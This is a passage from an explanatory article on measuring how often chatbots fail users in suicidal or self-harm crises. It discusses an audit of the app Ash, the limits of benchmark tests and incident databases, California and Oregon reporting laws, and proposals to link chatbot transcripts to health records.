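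The middle figure, 0.38%, is lower than the chance that a flagged user at risk gets no help, because it is a share of all 800 flagged conversations. These include 264 in which the psychologists found no risk and 456 that they never read because the classifier had already displayed its banner. Among flagged users at risk, Ash failed 3 of 80 (3.8%) if none of those 456 users was at risk, and 3 of 536 (0.6%) if all of them were.

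The random sample also tested the judge. Six of the 600 conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and the judge had flagged all six, for a measured sensitivity of 100%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 54%, because a judge with that sensitivity would still catch all six about 2.5% of the time. All six users received crisis resources, but by the same calculation, Ash could still be failing to provide them to up to 46% of users at risk.

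The researchers used the 54% to adjust their count from 3 failures to about 5.5. This adjustment doesn't account for the role of chance in the count itself. Even with a perfect judge, 3 failures in 20,000 conversations are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 440 per million.

### Did the test sets get real use wrong?

The researchers also ran Ash and six general-purpose models on four published test sets. One, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, has 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Ash gave potentially harmful answers 6.2% of the time, compared with 17% to 52% for the other models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. *Beyond Simulations* concludes that simulated test sets may misestimate how safe a chatbot is in real use.

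Ash's 6.2% on the test set is about 400 times the audit's 0.015%, but the first figure measures harmful content in the answers and the second measures missing crisis resources. If Ash had given a suicidal user a hotline number and also agreed that life was not worth living, the audit would have recorded a success. When the classifier displayed its banner, nobody checked what Ash itself had written.

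The conditions differed too. Every prompt in the test set was about a dangerous subject, whereas only about 1% of the real conversations involved suicide or self-injury. The test also used the model without the classifier or its banner. The audit therefore can't show that the test set was wrong.

The researchers have better evidence that some test sets have become too easy. Ash and all the general-purpose models scored close to 100% on two of the four sets, so those two can't distinguish between the models.

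The test sets consisted of fixed questions and scripted attempts to get around the safeguards, so none of this tests simulated users. A fair comparison would send simulated users through the complete Ash product and apply the audit's definition of failure to both sets of conversations. The audit data are too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't check the labels or try another definition. The audit did not look for delusions or mania, so it provides no evidence about them.

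### Why incident reports don't give a rate

An incident report usually begins with someone who has noticed a harm, such as a bereaved family, a doctor or a journalist. Public databases collect such cases, mostly from the news. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the number of recorded incidents mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = conversations exposed to the danger × failure rate × share of failures that get reported.

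Suppose an incident database lists one case in one year and four in the next. If three times as many people in crisis used chatbots in the second year, and press attention made each failure 2.7 times as likely to be reported, the failure rate would have roughly halved even though the count quadrupled. An analyst can't calculate the failure rate from the count without knowing how many people in crisis used chatbots and what share of failures was reported, and public data include neither figure.

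The share reported may also depend on what happens to earlier reports. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) uses a computer simulation to compare ways for a regulator to handle more reports than it can investigate. Dealing with the highest-priority reports first, many of which came from experts, reduced severe risks more effectively but could discourage ordinary users from reporting. The model assumes that experts report more damaging problems than ordinary users do, so it shows how this effect could arise but not how large it would be in practice.

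Despite these gaps, Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate a trend for their worked example, in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and get a bad response.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Individual harms in the OECD's incident monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 4 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
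| Estimated conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The number of entries is a poor guide to the number of harms. The 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost all of them from two entries that each summarised many cases. One of those two was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which measures distress, not bad replies.

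Under-reporting explains only part of the gap between a handful of recorded harms and an estimated 4 million. News reports mostly cover deaths and injuries, while the estimate includes every conversation in which the chatbot merely failed to discourage the user.

The estimate is also probably much too high. To get the number of conversations, the researchers applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to all US chatbot users. They multiplied this by the share of bad replies in OpenAI's own tests, which they put at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. But those tests deliberately used hard conversations. If chatbots failed a tenth as often in ordinary crisis conversations, the 2025 estimate would fall from 4 million to 400,000.

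The trend may be more reliable than the totals, because an error that inflates both years equally cancels out. On these estimates, the share of support conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. The researchers call wider use with a lower failure rate "Mitigating", although the estimated number of bad conversations rose by two-thirds. After allowing for rough uncertainty in each estimate, they gave that label a weight of 59%, with 32% for no clear trend and 10% for a worsening one. The estimated fall depends heavily on assuming that OpenAI's test results reflect progress in real use, and at other companies.

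Their framework also ranks direct measurements as best, followed by combinations of partial sources and then by experts' estimates. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate.

### What operators must report by law

Several new laws will require operators to disclose more data, but not a failure rate. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to report annually, from 1 July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and to describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post the data online, and they may not contain personal information. The law defines companion chatbots as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship,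 and excludes customer-service bots.

Oregon requires similar figures by 31 December each year, according to the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary*. *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, by the law firm Miller Nash, explains that operators in Oregon and Washington must publish the information instead of sending it to a state agency.

A count of referrals can't show which chatbot is safer. Suppose two services each have 1,000 users at risk, and one refers 950 of them to a crisis line while the other refers 600. A reader could take the second service's lower count as a sign that fewer of its users are in distress, because its report leaves out the 400 people it missed. A growing service would also report more referrals even if nothing else had changed, and California's law doesn't require it to report its total number of conversations.

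California passed a further law in September 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, which supported the bill, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps the annual referral report and adds several duties concerning users under 18:

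- From July 2027, operators that admit children must give outsiders a way to report child safety incidents to them directly.
- If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years.
- Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children. If it tested the chatbot only on public benchmarks, it must explain why it did nothing more.
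- The state's Attorney General must set up a public complaints channel by January 2028.

The benchmark rule gives operators a reason to run their own simulations before a release, but outside researchers gain less. The July version of the bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), would have let people who report an incident see other reports, and would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. The signed law contains neither provision, but it requires large operators to publish short summaries of their safety audits, starting with audits due by 2029.

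Laws on incidents in the strict sense are even narrower. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents for some systems but doesn't require authorities to publish them. California's law on frontier AI developers and a similar one in New York cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, so neither would normally cover a single user's suicide.

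### Linking conversations to health records

Even complete reports from operators would not show what happened to users after they closed the chat. Morrin argues that a transcript can't reliably reveal a person's mental state, since two people may write similar things in very different conditions and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. He calls for a surveillance system led by clinicians with three parts:

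1. Clinicians file a brief report whenever they suspect that a chatbot played a role in an episode of illness.
2. Patients who consent donate their transcripts.
3. Researchers link the transcripts to health records, including hospital admissions, detentions under mental health law, changes of medication and self-harm.

Because these records are so sensitive, the system would need to store names separately, collect as little data as possible, and give researchers access only in secure facilities.

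Morrin hopes this would move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators". Reports from clinics alone would not do that, because clinicians mostly see people who are already ill. Suppose 40 of every 100 people admitted with mania had been talking to a chatbot for hours a day. That would mean little if 40 of every 100 similar people who stayed well had done the same, so the system would also need records from chatbot users who did not fall ill.

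A difference between the groups would still not prove that the chatbot was the cause. People who are becoming manic sleep less and may spend the extra hours chatting, and the patient in the London case described earlier had also taken several drugs. Morrin suggests supervised, low-risk experiments in which volunteers use different chatbot settings, such as more or less flattering ones, then report how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence, and how strongly they want to continue. This could show that a type of reply changes people's thinking, which would help operators decide which failures in a simulation matter most.

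### Using the three sources together

| | Simulation | Review of real conversations | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have users already met the failure? | No, if it runs before release | Yes | Yes, and someone has often come to harm |
| Privacy | Little risk, unless profiles copy real people | Reviewers read intimate disclosures | Personal details may become public |
| Access for outsiders | Possible through an ordinary account | Rare without the operator's help | Public databases, but few transcripts |
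| Knowledge of outcomes | None | Little, unless the user returns | Often known, though the cause may be disputed |
| Situations not yet seen | Can include ones no user has been in | Only what users have already done | Only what someone noticed and reported |

Simulation can test situations that haven't yet come up in real use, but only those that its designers think of or its models generate. One Ash user had invented a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting on the urge. The classifier missed the later messages that used only the code, while the conversational model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. A designer would be unlikely to invent such a user without having seen one, but could easily create many variations afterwards.

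Incident reports can supply scenarios in the same way, as they did for the MIT study's 18 cases. They are especially useful for harms that develop over weeks, because a family or a doctor may know about lost sleep and missed medication as well as the chat. But an incident that made the news may be unusual, so its prominence is no guide to what share of the simulations it should get.

Real traffic can supply that share. In the Ash audit, 6 of the 600 randomly chosen conversations (1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 2.2%) involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If Ash fails in 0.015% of all conversations, the conditional failure rate is about 1.5% (0.015% divided by 1%). Both figures are rough, and they apply to a mental health app, where such conversations are probably much more common than on a general chatbot.

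With these numbers, an operator could test a repair before releasing it. For failures like the one in which a user wrote "SH" just before leaving, the operator could build simulated users who mention self-harm briefly, indirectly or in abbreviations, and run them on the old version first. At a conditional failure rate of 1.5%, 200 such conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If the old version passes all 200, the simulated users are probably easier to help than the real ones, and a clean result for the repaired version would be weak evidence that the repair works.

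If the old version fails, the operator can run the same simulated users on the repaired version, with enough conversations to show that the failure rate has fallen. The operator should also review real conversations after the release, because the repair may work only on the simulated users. The review must cover about 20,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding a failure that still occurs at the old rate.
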